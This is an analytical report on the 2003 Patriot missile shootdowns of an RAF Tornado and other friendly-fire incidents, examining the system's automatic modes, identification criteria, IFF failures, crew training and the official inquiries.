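# Missing warning signals in the 2003 Patriot shootdowns of allied aircraft

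## How a Patriot battery identified and engaged targets in 2003

Patriot is a US Army air and missile defence system. A ground radar detects and tracks objects in the air, a computer classifies them, and launchers fire guided missiles at those identified as threats. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. On 23 March a battery fired on a Royal Air Force Tornado that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 after the system had reported a ballistic missile where there was none. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army study of how well the system suited its operators, counted these among eleven engagements by US Patriot units in the war. The other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles.

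The full US investigations are not public, and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, released only a short summary of its classified study. Outsiders know how the batteries worked that spring mostly from that summary, the RAF's inquiry, Army handbooks, and Hawley, an engineering psychologist whose team read documents from the boards of inquiry.

### The battery and its task

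A Patriot battery is a firing unit made up of a radar, a control station with its crew, and several launchers. An Army handbook chapter, *Patriot Air Defense System*, lists eight launchers to a battery, each with four missiles of the older PAC-2 type or sixteen of the newer PAC-3, which had not yet entered service when the Army wrote the chapter. A PAC-2 missile explodes close to its target, while a PAC-3 missile has to hit it. The control station is a truck-mounted shelter that houses the weapons control computer and the operators' consoles. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a crew of two at those consoles: a tactical control officer, who identifies tracks and decides on engagements, and an assistant, who helps with the track information and fires the missile.

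The Army first bought Patriot to shoot down aircraft, but after the 1991 Gulf War it used the system mainly against tactical ballistic missiles, short-range weapons that fly a largely unpowered arc to their target. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's assigned role in 2003 was to defend against ballistic missiles, and it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles but had no assigned role against aircraft. Up to 40 US batteries and 22 from four other nations were deployed, and their radars tracked whatever flew through their sectors, most of it friendly.

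### From radar echo to launch

The sequence begins with a track, which is the computer's running record of the position, speed and direction of something the radar appears to be following. The computer infers tracks from radar echoes, so it can hold a false track that corresponds to no real object.

The software then classifies the track as a type such as aircraft, anti-radiation missile or ballistic missile. The fullest public description of this step is in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British summary of the RAF inquiry. Patriot recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the absence of a reply to an identification signal. The programmed criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many models available worldwide and were, in the Ministry's words, "very broad". People wrote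 the criteria in advance, without machine learning, and the software labelled any track that met them, however odd the circumstances. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, calls such logic brittle because it handles clear cases well but has little capacity for ambiguous ones, which are left to the operators if they have the time and skill.

Before an engagement, a unit loads tables of setup data that affect how the system fights. Operators did not necessarily know what was in these tables. In *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an Army information paper from that September, Douglas (2003) listed "minimal" general knowledge of the data, its origin and its effect on the air battle as a training problem.

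The identification signal is part of a system called IFF (identification friend or foe). A ground interrogator transmits a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. Two of the five modes are relevant here. Mode 1 is an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, and Mode 4 is encrypted. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. A friendly aircraft will also appear silent if its transponder is broken or the battery has not loaded its code.

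An anti-radiation missile carries no coalition transponder, so a missing reply fits that classification. The Ministry of Defence concluded that a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. On that account, the missing reply had already counted towards the classification, so a crew who saw the anti-radiation missile symbol and then noted that the track had not replied did not gain a second, independent piece of evidence.

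Each track had an identity as well as a type. The handbook chapter lists the identities as unknown, friendly and hostile, which Bertuccelli says the console showed in amber, green and red respectively. The crew saw a symbol on a map-like display, and for the Tornado that symbol indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. Neither the handbook chapter, nor Bertuccelli's slides, nor the Ministry's summary mentions a score, percentage or other measure of how well a track fitted its type, though the console may have had one. Calling these classifications "confident" can only mean that the crew saw a definite label, not that anyone knew how likely it was to be right.

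In principle, the operators become involved at this point. Hawley describes the process as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The radar and computer observe. The operators then add outside information and context, apply the rules of engagement (the orders governing when a crew may fire) and decide whether to shoot. Bertuccelli notes that a crew could check a label by calling up the track's flight history on the console, or by drawing on other sources such as AWACS, the Air Force's airborne radar aircraft, when those links worked.

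If the engagement goes ahead, the computer sends a launch command to a launcher by fibre-optic cable or radio. The radar picks up the outgoing missile and opens a two-way data link with it. The computer then steers the missile close to the target, where the missile's own seeker takes over. An operator can still abort the missile in flight, but somebody has to notice within seconds that the target was mislabelled, when the only new information may be the target's track.

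### Automatic mode and the state of the launchers

The operator's control over firing depended on the system's mode. In semi-automatic mode, the system did not fire until an operator authorised the engagement, whereas in automatic mode it fired on a qualifying track unless an operator stopped it. Engineers had taken the automatic logic from an older system for nuclear missile defence, and Hawley judged that it gave operators few opportunities to influence an engagement other than by stopping it.

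*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes the switch from semi-automatic to automatic mode using a distinction from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. People and computers share control when they handle different parts of a task at the same time, and trade control when one hands the task over to the other. A Patriot operator who switches to automatic for a ballistic missile is trading control to the computer. Sheridan also ranked automation on a scale of ten levels. Semi-automatic mode is at the fifth level, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and automatic mode is at the sixth, where the operator has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. An operator who does nothing, whether unsure, distracted or slow, therefore prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode but permits one in automatic mode.

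Batteries could treat different types of track differently. Hawley refers to units in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that crews could let the computer handle ballistic missiles without giving it authority over everything else. This protected aircraft only if they were classified correctly.

Launchers could be set separately to ready or standby, and could fire only when ready. After the Tornado loss, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, apparently because they wanted a second look at each track before firing. The table shows how the system mode and launcher setting combine for a track that qualifies for engagement.

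| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

In automatic mode, moving from standby to ready releases a missile without any further command. Someone used to thinking of readiness as preparation for a later decision would take the order to mean that a launch still needed a separate command. This misunderstanding is central to the F/A-18 case.

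### Who could order a battery to fire

The battalion command post, which Patriot documents call the Information and Coordination Central, was the level of command above the batteries. The handbook chapter describes two people at its consoles, a tactical director and an assistant, with a panel between them that shows the status of every battery. The tactical director controlled the batteries' engagements. Two voice circuits connected the command post to each battery. The tactical director and the battery's control officer used one for identification and radar reports, and their assistants used the other for engagements. A data link carried the tracks.

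A battery also depended on its battalion for information from outside the Patriot system. The battalion's command post could exchange data with its brigade or directly with the Air Force's control network. A battery's equipment could exchange data only in Patriot's own format, so data from an AWACS aircraft or a Navy ship had to reach it through the battalion. When that link was poor, the crew had little information beyond what their own radar provided. The Defense Science Board wrote that a battery "can be very much alone" and found that the link was weak in some cases during the war.

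Authority over air defence fire lay higher still and was split between two services. The Combined Air Operations Centre at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, under a US Air Force general, coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of all air defence. The Land Component Commander at Camp Doha in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's ground-based air defence. The Ministry of Defence adds that liaison staff worked in both headquarters and at the local Air Force control centre. In practice the Army ran the batteries, and an Air Force authority controlled when they could engage, except when the rules let a unit act by itself.

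Self-defence was one such case. Ballistic missiles seem to have been another, judging by Hawley's account of what changed after the second loss. The Air Force then required its specific authorisation for every Patriot shot, which Hawley treats as a new restriction and one that was often impractical against ballistic missiles.

### Why the two missile labels shortened the decision

Short flight times made this impractical. Bertuccelli gives flight times of six to seven minutes for Iraq's Al Hussein missile and three to four for the Al Samoud. Crews had to detect and engage the FROG-7 rocket within roughly 90 seconds, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, which draws on the history written by the Army's missile defence command.

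Bertuccelli estimates that detection takes about 20 seconds. The crew then need 10 to 60 seconds to verify the launch, the expected point of impact and the identity of the track, and another 20 to select a launcher and load data into the missile. The total is between 50 and 100 seconds. These figures come from student slides, which are a modest source, and the steps may overlap. If the figures are roughly right, though, a careful crew could use up all of a FROG-7's 90 seconds before firing. Verification is the only step that can be shortened much, and it is also the only one that might catch a wrong label.

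The stakes also favored firing. Bertuccelli estimated that a missile that got through might kill thousands, while a mistaken launch at an aircraft might kill fewer than ten. Commanders also feared that missiles might carry chemical warheads. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic operating protocol, with crews trained to trust the software, but objected that the war in Iraq did not involve such heavy attacks.

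An anti-radiation missile shortens the time to decide for a different reason: it targets the battery's own radar. A crew that waits for a higher headquarters to confirm the threat may lose the radar, and possibly their lives. The rules of engagement therefore allowed a battery to fire in self-defence, which meant that a track's classification affected whether the crew could fire. A track classified as an aircraft was outside Patriot's assigned role, but the two operators in the shelter could fire on it if it was reclassified as an anti-radiation missile and was heading for the radar. The Ministry of Defence says the operators who shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds.

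### Validated conditions, anomaly signals and halt conditions

This report uses three further terms for analysis that are not part of Patriot doctrine. *Validated conditions* are the threats, traffic, equipment states and crew tasks for which testing had shown that the system worked acceptably. The definition includes crew tasks because a battery depends on its crew as well as its equipment. For example, the Army assumed that operators could compensate for known errors in track classification, but Hawley found that no test had verified this. A battery that relied on its crew to catch these errors was therefore outside validated conditions, even if all its equipment worked.

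An *anomaly signal* is an observable sign that an engagement may lie outside those conditions. Examples are a ballistic missile track that a neighbouring radar with the same view does not show, and the loss of the data link to the battalion. A person or some part of the system must be able to detect the sign early enough to affect the engagement, but the sign need not prove that the label is wrong.

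A *halt condition* is a rule that stops an engagement, or returns it to a person for a fresh decision, when an anomaly signal appears. Patriot could be stopped through semi-automatic mode, launcher standby or the abort command, but none of these was a halt condition by itself because none depended on an anomaly signal. The standby order after the Tornado loss held back every launch, whether against a real missile or a false track, and the tactical director had to work out which was which.

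## The Tornado shot down on 23 March 2003

The first of the two losses came early in the air campaign, when a Patriot missile destroyed an RAF Tornado GR4A, serial number ZG710. The aircraft was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. It was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait but 23:48 on 22 March in universal time, so British documents often give the earlier date. The Ministry of Defence's online notice *Flight Lieutenant Kevin Barry Main and Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams killed* identifies Main as the pilot and Williams as the navigator, both of IX (B) Squadron.

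The RAF's Board of Inquiry worked alongside the US Army's investigators and had the aircraft's accident data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. The published summary of its findings, dated May 2004, is six pages long. According to the Ministry of Defence web page introducing it, *Military aircraft accident summary*, the Directorate of Air Staff writes such summaries in non-technical language. The board's summary therefore gives its conclusions about the battery but little of the data behind them, such as the speeds and angles in the missile criteria or a timed log of the engagement.

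### The flight and the engagement

Ground crew tested the Tornado's Mode 4 IFF before the engines started, and it passed. The aircraft flew its mission, which BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) describes as a bombing raid on Baghdad, as part of a larger package of coalition aircraft. After returning to Kuwaiti airspace, the crew went through their checks and noted that the IFF switches were in the right positions. The pilot then began to descend towards Ali Al Salem, from 23,000 feet according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). A Patriot missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet and killed both men instantly, before either had started to eject.

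A Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their system tracked the Tornado. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile and appeared on their display with that symbol. An IFF interrogation brought no reply, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional articles, they fired a single missile. FlightGlobal (2004) identifies it as a PAC-3. The Ministry gives neither detail.

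The Ministry also does not name the engagement mode, though it describes the crew as launching the missile. *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons by Paul Scharre, describes the person who made the decision as a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. A person therefore seems to have decided to shoot, based on a label the computer had supplied.

The battery's position is uncertain. The Times put it on the border between Kuwait and Iraq, about 16 miles from the Tornado when the missile struck, but BBC News gave 16 miles as the distance from the aircraft to its air base. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT master's thesis, places the battery near Camp Doha, which the Ministry mentions only as an Army headquarters. Outsiders therefore cannot check how closely the Tornado's return route pointed at the radar.

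### How a normal descent met the missile criteria

ZG710 began to match the software's description of an anti-radiation missile when it started to descend, because such a missile, launched from an aircraft, also comes down from height towards a radar. It is hard to judge how strong the resemblance was, because the sources describe the descent differently. McCarthy writes that the Tornado was making a combat landing, in which a pilot stays high until just before the approach and then dives towards the runway. The Times also reports that the pilot lost height rapidly. The Ministry does not mention a dive and says only that the aircraft followed the published speed and height procedures for a return to Ali Al Salem.

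The board attributed the problem to basing the criteria on missiles from around the world. Criteria broad enough to cover all those models also fit a descending jet. The board thought they should have been "much tauter, based on the known threat from Iraq".

One argument for wide criteria is that, as McCarthy points out, the Army deploys Patriot units all over the world, and they have to recognise many different missiles. Criteria that are too narrow could miss a weapon that intelligence officers had not foreseen, and the radar and its crew could be lost. The danger of a false match depends on how many friendly aircraft fly nearby and how reliably they identify themselves. Friendly aircraft were flying throughout Kuwait, while Iraq, according to The Times, fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems during the war. The crew could not have known that on the night, but the board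 did not rely on hindsight, because its standard was the threat already known at the time.

It is less clear who could have narrowed the criteria in the field. Scharre writes that Patriot operators in 2003 had a few modes to choose from and did not write the rules the automation followed. McCarthy thinks the battalion could have sent narrower criteria by voice and the crew could have typed them into tables on the console. He cites no manual or witness for this, and the Ministry does not confirm it.

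Scharre contrasts Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air defence system. Officers on an Aegis ship write firing rules for the region they are heading to. On arrival, they switch the rules on with the weapons disabled by a hardware key and watch whether anything in the local environment would make the ship fire. A Patriot battery could in principle have run a similar trial with its launchers on standby. Ordinary traffic would probably not have exposed this error, though, because a Mode 4 reply was enough to stop the system from labelling an aircraft a missile. To expose it, someone would have had to descend towards the battery with the transponder off. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) quotes Scharre as writing that operational testing had already revealed the danger.

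### The cues and who could see them

Several facts suggested either that the aircraft was friendly or that the battery had less information than usual. Different people knew these facts, and nobody could put them together in the time available. The table below is partly inference, because the Ministry describes what the battery lacked more fully than what its crew noticed.

| Cue | Tornado crew | Patriot crew | Other people |
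|---|---|---|---|
| No Mode 4 reply | Unaware | Could see it | Any unit that interrogated the aircraft in flight |
| Mode 1 codes not loaded in the battery | Unaware | Could have checked beforehand | Battalion could have asked beforehand |
| No data link to the battalion | Unaware | Knew | Battalion and the neighbouring battery knew |
| Aircraft on the published return route | Knew | Probably not on their display | Air traffic controllers knew |
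| Lead Tornado with working IFF, if The Cove is right | Had no reason to doubt it | Perhaps on their display | Controllers could have seen it |
| Flight path about to change | Knew | Could see it only by waiting | Controllers could expect it |

When the crew decided to fire, they could see that the track had not returned a Mode 4 reply, which wrongly suggested that it was hostile. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked throughout the engagement, so the fault was in the aircraft, but the crew could not tell that from inside the shelter. Interrogating the track again would only have repeated a result that the software had already taken into account.

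Mode 1 should have provided a second check, but the battery did not have the codes loaded. The crew or their battalion could have discovered this before any aircraft came near. The board judged that the missing codes made the accident more likely. How much more likely depends on whether Mode 1 on the Tornado was still working, which the Ministry does not address. McCarthy describes Mode 1 as a double-check on Mode 4, but if the whole transponder had lost power, even a battery with the right codes would have received no reply on either mode.

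The codes were missing partly because the battery was isolated. Its communications suite was still in transit from the United States, so it had no data link of its own. It could contact the battalion only by radio, through a nearby battery that had voice and data links. The Ministry calls this autonomous operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its battalion, not that a computer was acting without people.

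The relay was probably too slow to help during the engagement. McCarthy doubts that the crew could have reached someone at the battalion and established that the track was harmless before they had to decide. But even a slow channel might have been fast enough to pass on setup information beforehand, and McCarthy notes that the crew could have obtained the Mode 1 codes from another source and entered them by hand. The board suggested only that the poor connections might have contributed to the difficulty in receiving the codes, and the Ministry does not explain why nobody found another way to get them.

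The battery also lacked the wider air picture, the combined view of air traffic that other radars and headquarters share. The board thought a better picture would probably have helped the crew recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. According to McCarthy, operating without the link was a deliberate choice, made because nearby troops needed protection from ballistic missiles. That need was a serious reason to keep the radar on, but a weaker reason to leave the crew with full freedom to fire at supposed anti-radiation missiles. The Ministry does not mention any tightening of the self-defence rules to compensate for the missing information.

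According to The Cove, the battery was under a "weapons tight" order, which let the crew engage any target identified as hostile. This gives friendly aircraft some protection if the identification comes from separate evidence. Here the track counted as hostile because it was labeled a missile, so the order added no further check.

The Tornado, ZG710, was following a route set by coalition procedures, and according to The Cove, air traffic control had cleared it to land. Patriot batteries can normally overlay such routes on their radar picture through digital links, but the battery that shot it down had no such link. The board concluded that ZG710 might have taken a different route if the people who wrote the procedures had considered where the Patriot batteries were and the likely arcs of their missiles. Instead, it descended towards a radar whose software treated that kind of path as an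 attack.

The lead Tornado may have offered another clue, since The Cove states that its IFF was working. If so, and if the battery interrogated it, the crew's display should have shown a friendly aircraft not far from the supposed missile and on a similar path. This is conjecture, because The Cove gives no source and the Ministry does not discuss the lead aircraft's IFF or the distance between the two jets. The flight history on the console might also have helped. If the radar had followed ZG710 before the descent, the history would have shown something that cruised like an aircraft and was only later labelled a missile. The Ministry does not state when the radar first picked up ZG710.

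Finally, the Tornado's flight path was about to change. A pilot approaching a runway will level off or turn, whereas a missile homing on a radar must keep heading towards it. The board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But Patriot training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew's training had also focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on identifying false alarms.

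### A transponder fault with no cockpit warning

The board concluded that ZG710's IFF had a fault the aircrew did not know about. It ruled out external damage and the navigator having switched the system off, whether by accident or on purpose. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure. Investigators found that certain power failures might produce no warning in the cockpit. The navigator checked the IFF switches at the appropriate times and confirmed that they were set correctly, but this could not show him whether the transponder was replying.

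There were procedures for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could follow them only if they knew about the failure. Even a warning light might not have been enough, because the board also found the instructions for flying without IFF misleading.

Nobody has established when the transponder stopped working. The test before engine start covered only Mode 4, in line with the procedures of the time. McCarthy points out that ground crew who test with the codes they have just loaded can confirm that the equipment works but not that the codes are right. The board, however, attributed the lack of response to a fault, not to wrong codes.

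An RAF Regiment unit equipped with Rapier, a British short-range air defence missile, regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft. It did not report ZG710 or log a fault. That would suggest the transponder worked at take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during the mission. McCarthy suggests that the Rapier unit's equipment may have failed, or that its crew may not have interrogated ZG710 or may have overlooked the missing reply. A fault that began after take-off could also explain this, if no other unit recorded a reply before then.

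If the transponder was not working for much of the flight, other coalition units had that long to notice the missing replies. McCarthy writes that controllers, for example those aboard AWACS, commonly interrogate aircraft entering controlled airspace, and he asks why nobody reported the problem. The Ministry does not say whether any controller interrogated ZG710. A missing reply is easy to overlook unless someone is assigned to check for one, and the RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended such a check after every take-off.

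An anonymous commenter on The Cove's article alleges that engineers knew of a persistent IFF fault before the aircraft deployed. The commenter refers to documents and testimony but does not reproduce them, and the allegation is unverified.

### How long the crew had to decide

The board estimated about one minute for the decision. The Cove repeats that estimate and also gives three minutes for the longer interval from the aircraft's classification as a missile to its destruction, which includes the Patriot missile's flight.

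The missile's flight probably does not account for the other two minutes. If the target was about 16 miles away, a missile flying at twice the speed of sound would have reached it in roughly 40 seconds, and Patriot missiles are faster than that. Either the crew took longer than a minute, or the interval began before the symbol appeared, or the figure is wrong.

The aircraft's loss of height provides a rough check on the timing. If ZG710 began descending from 23,000 feet at the moment it was classified, it lost about 5,060 feet before the missile hit. Over three minutes, that is around 1,700 feet a minute, a gentle rate for a military jet. Over 90 seconds, it is about 3,400 feet a minute, which better fits The Times' account of a rapid descent. Both rates are possible, so the calculation does not establish which interval is correct.

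The Times describes the Tornado as 16 miles, or one minute's flying time, from the battery. That implies a speed of 960 miles an hour, which is well above the speed of sound and hard to believe of an aircraft keeping to a published approach speed. Perhaps the newspaper's source was describing how long the supposed missile would have taken to arrive.

The board's figure deserves the most weight, because the board had recorded data and witness statements from both sides. Hawley's estimate of less than ten seconds may cover only a narrower step, such as the final choice after the crew had read the symbol and interrogated the track. Even a full minute left little time to consult anyone, but the crew may have been able to hold fire for part of it. The board did not say how long the crew would have had to wait for the reclassification. They could have waited 20 seconds and still defended themselves,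 but waiting longer than the minute available would have meant accepting the risk that the missile was real.

### Eight contributory factors and one transponder

The board named eight contributory factors. Five concerned Patriot: the anti-radiation missile criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and crew training, the battery's autonomous operation, and its IFF procedures. Another was the state of the Tornado's IFF. The other two were aircraft routing and airspace control measures, and the orders and instructions available to aircrew.

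The board did not rank these factors, but it was more confident about some than others. It stated without qualification that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. It said that a delay would probably have led to reclassification, that a better air picture would have made a correct identification more likely, and that different procedures might have led to a different route. These differences partly reflect how the system worked, since a reply directly affected the software's classification, whereas the effect of better information depended on what several people would have done with it.

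US Central Command, which ran the war, released its own conclusions on 14 May 2004. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that officials attributed the misidentification to a failure of the aircraft's transponder. The investigators found that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence and had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. They found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

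The two accounts are consistent on the facts, and the RAF board also found that the crew had complied with the rules. But the accounts present different causes. The accident would not have happened without the transponder failure, but the same is true of the broad criteria if tighter ones would have excluded the Tornado's descent. A statement that names only the transponder gives the impression that Patriot worked properly on bad information from the aircraft.

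On the same day, Ivor Caplin, a junior defence minister, gave Parliament a fuller account, in which he said that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). He said the rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop the system from classifying a friendly aircraft without working IFF as an anti-radiation missile. This implies that the rules should have allowed for a broken transponder. It also changes the significance of the finding that the crew were not negligent, because if they did what their orders and training required, then those orders and training permitted them to kill two allied airmen.

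Flight International (2004) quoted the Ministry as describing "unique circumstances". The combination may well have been unusual, but it is ordinary for equipment to arrive late in wars, for electrical components to fail, and for jets to descend towards their bases. A battery that could not cope with all three together was at risk of encountering them for as long as it stayed on duty in that condition.

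The Ministry described the crew as fully trained, Flight International as newly trained, and The Times as inexperienced. All three descriptions can be true, because the board criticized the content of the training. Ding argues that more experienced operators would probably not have reduced the risk of such accidents much, since Patriot's identification problems left them very little time or information for overriding the computer. This is persuasive about identifying the track, since no amount of skill could have read an identity from a silent transponder, but less persuasive about the decision to fire. Holding fire briefly required no extra information, only a crew who knew that a descending friendly jet could produce this symbol.

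### The inquest and the unpublished report

The inquest into the two deaths was held in Oxford in 2006. The coroner, Andrew Walker, recorded a narrative verdict, which describes how someone died instead of choosing a standard category such as accident. BBC News reported on 31 October that he had called the deaths "entirely avoidable" and the Patriot crew inadequately trained. The Irish Examiner's *British airman's death 'entirely avoidable'* reports that he blamed a series of "glaring failures" for the Tornado being labelled a missile.

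Walker also criticised the decision to place an autonomous battery so close to a busy flight path. In its public summary, the board had instead considered whether a different route would have kept the aircraft away from the battery. Moving the battery or rerouting the aircraft could have separated them. The coroner's criticism puts more of the responsibility on the people who deployed the battery, who knew that it lacked the full air picture.

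The RAF board of inquiry took 12 months to investigate, against a departmental target of 14 weeks, according to the parliamentary Select Committee on Public Accounts' *Twenty-First Report* (2007). The board had waited for QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, to study the Tornado's IFF, and had struggled to obtain American technical data in a format that British systems could use. Publication took another two months while officials notified the next of kin.

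According to the committee, the Ministry had agreed to publish all its board reports on fratricide. It does not appear to have published a full report on ZG710, and the six-page summary remains the most detailed official account available.

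## False missile tracks and the F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

The RAF board investigated one accident, and its summary contains little about how other Patriot batteries were performing. Since before the invasion, crews in Kuwait had been seeing false tracks of ballistic missiles. One battery fired at such a track about 12 hours before the Tornado's loss. The day after the loss, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot radar that was tracking it. The Tornado's case was different because it was a real aircraft with a silent transponder, but these events make it harder to accept that the circumstances of its loss were "unique".

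### False tracks before the invasion

The fullest account is *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report for the Dallas television station KTVT. Robert Riggs and two colleagues were embedded with the Army's 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, in Kuwait. He is a good witness to what appeared on the consoles and how people reacted, but he could not see what was in the sky. The ground rules for embedded journalists barred him from reporting the problem at the time, and his account dates from almost a year later.

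Riggs reports that the consoles sometimes showed a friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile and more often showed a missile where there was nothing. In the battalion's operations centre at Camp Virginia, soldiers were watching the symbol of an incoming missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted "Don't shoot!" The soldiers then told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. He saw the interruption himself but relied on the soldiers' account for the aircraft. He does not explain how the Raytheon employee knew, though the employee evidently had information that the people at the consoles lacked.

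Commanders and soldiers said they had never seen such tracks before Kuwait. Riggs watched the battalion's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Joe Fischetti, demand an explanation from a Raytheon representative. The company's on-site trainer said he could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks for practice, so crews had to learn to recognise them on live equipment.

Iraq fired no missiles at US forces until the invasion had begun, according to the Arms Control Association. Any Iraqi missile that appeared to be heading for those forces before then was therefore false, and the Army could have measured its false-alarm rate by counting them in the place where it was about to fight. One of the battalion's officers was writing daily reports on the problem and told Riggs that they went to higher command. No public document shows that anyone there tallied the reports.

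The false tracks also made crews doubt real ones. After a battery shot down the first Iraqi missile over Kuwait on 20 March, a soldier in the control station told Riggs he had at first wondered whether the missile was real. Hesitating might keep a crew from shooting down a friendly aircraft, but it might also let a missile through.

### A launch at nothing on 22 March

*"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), a post on Military.com, quotes Riggs's July 2004 report on logs of the air battle. According to one log entry, on the third day of the war a battery "auto engaged a spurious track. Missile fired before they could override." Riggs placed this about 12 hours before the Tornado's loss, which would put the firing on the afternoon of 22 March in Kuwait.

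If the log is accurate, a battery in automatic mode had launched at a false track before any allied aircraft was lost, and its operators had been too slow to stop it. Hawley's count of eleven engagements does not include this launch, perhaps because he counted only engagements of real objects. The Army's claim of nine intercepts out of nine also excludes it, since that figure covers only the Iraqi missiles that Patriot engaged.

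According to the log, "Space command" also confirmed that the track was spurious. US satellites can detect the heat of a missile launch, so a ballistic track with no matching launch should have aroused suspicion. But this check had two weaknesses in 2003. The Army's information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists a failure to receive early warning of ballistic missiles on two of the networks meant to carry it. It also says Patriot would probably be the only system to detect short-range missiles in Kuwait. A battery that had received no launch warning therefore could not tell whether no missile had been launched, the satellites had missed the launch, or the warning had not got through.

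Riggs put the number of false tracks before and during the invasion in the hundreds. Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles in the war, so the share of missile symbols that were real can be roughly estimated. If there were 200 false tracks and each real missile appeared once, about one symbol in ten was real. If each real missile appeared on five batteries' screens, the share rises to a little over a third. Crews may have recognised many of the false tracks at once, so the symbols they still believed after checking were presumably more reliable. Even so, on these estimates, false tracks were too common to justify training crews to trust the system.

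### The F-16 near Najaf

On 24 March a US Air Force F-16 was flying about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf when its pilot received a warning that a ground radar had locked on to him. He fired an AGM-88 HARM, a missile that homes in on radar signals, and it struck the radar of a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. A US defence official explained that the radar stood some distance from the main battery, according to an agency report in Dawn, *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003).

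The F-16 fired on the Patriot radar on Monday, 24 March. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, written the day after the attack, reports that US Central Command announced on Tuesday that it had happened on Monday. Some accounts, including Fox News' April report *CENTCOM*, date the attack to 25 March, probably because that was the day of the announcement.

Accounts of the damage differ. Central Command reported only that the missile had damaged the radar, while the official quoted in Dawn said it had knocked the radar out. The Washington Post, as quoted in *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces — Again* (2003), wrote that the missile destroyed the "radar dish", although Patriot's antenna is a flat panel. The HARM most likely put the radar out of action. It is not known whether the Army could repair it.

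It is unclear whether the Patriot battery was preparing to fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reports that it was, but Central Command's spokesman said only that its radar had locked on. Patriot radars routinely track friendly aircraft, and a cockpit warning cannot show what the battery's crew intends. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told the newspaper that the pilot may have thought he was facing an Iraqi missile site.

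Two publications from the summer of 2003 state that the crew had taken cover and left the battery in automatic mode, but their accounts of how the system identified the F-16 contradict each other. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* states that the radar mistook the aircraft for an enemy. StrategyPage (2003), which gives no source, states that the crew took cover because of Iraqi mortar fire and that the software apparently recognised the aircraft from its IFF signal.

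Riggs, who was there, describes in The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) a flash of white light, after which everyone around him thought Iraqi mortars were shelling them. The supposed mortar attack may therefore have been the HARM itself, and later retellings may have wrongly placed it before the strike. None of these accounts describes the battery launching anything, which it should have done if it was in automatic mode with its launchers ready and a track labelled hostile. The incident is thus weak evidence that Patriot had misclassified the F-16.

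The F-16's attack on the Patriot radar is better evidence of how far trust between the Air Force and the Army had fallen. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* draws on *The Unseen War*, Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air campaign. Lambeth reports that Patriot radars locked on to a number of allied pilots, who manoeuvred hard, released chaff (metallic strips that confuse radar) and called AWACS crews to get the battery to break its lock. One F-16 pilot was glad that nobody had been hurt, but also that the radar could no longer target them.

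The F-16's attack is also relevant to the Tornado shootdown. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told The Register that the HARM was the only anti-radiation missile in the theatre. If so, any real anti-radiation missile flying towards a Patriot battery came from a coalition aircraft. A battery would still have had reason to shoot down a HARM fired by mistake, but the chance that a given anti-radiation track was an Iraqi weapon was close to zero, and the crew's rules gave them no way to take that into account.

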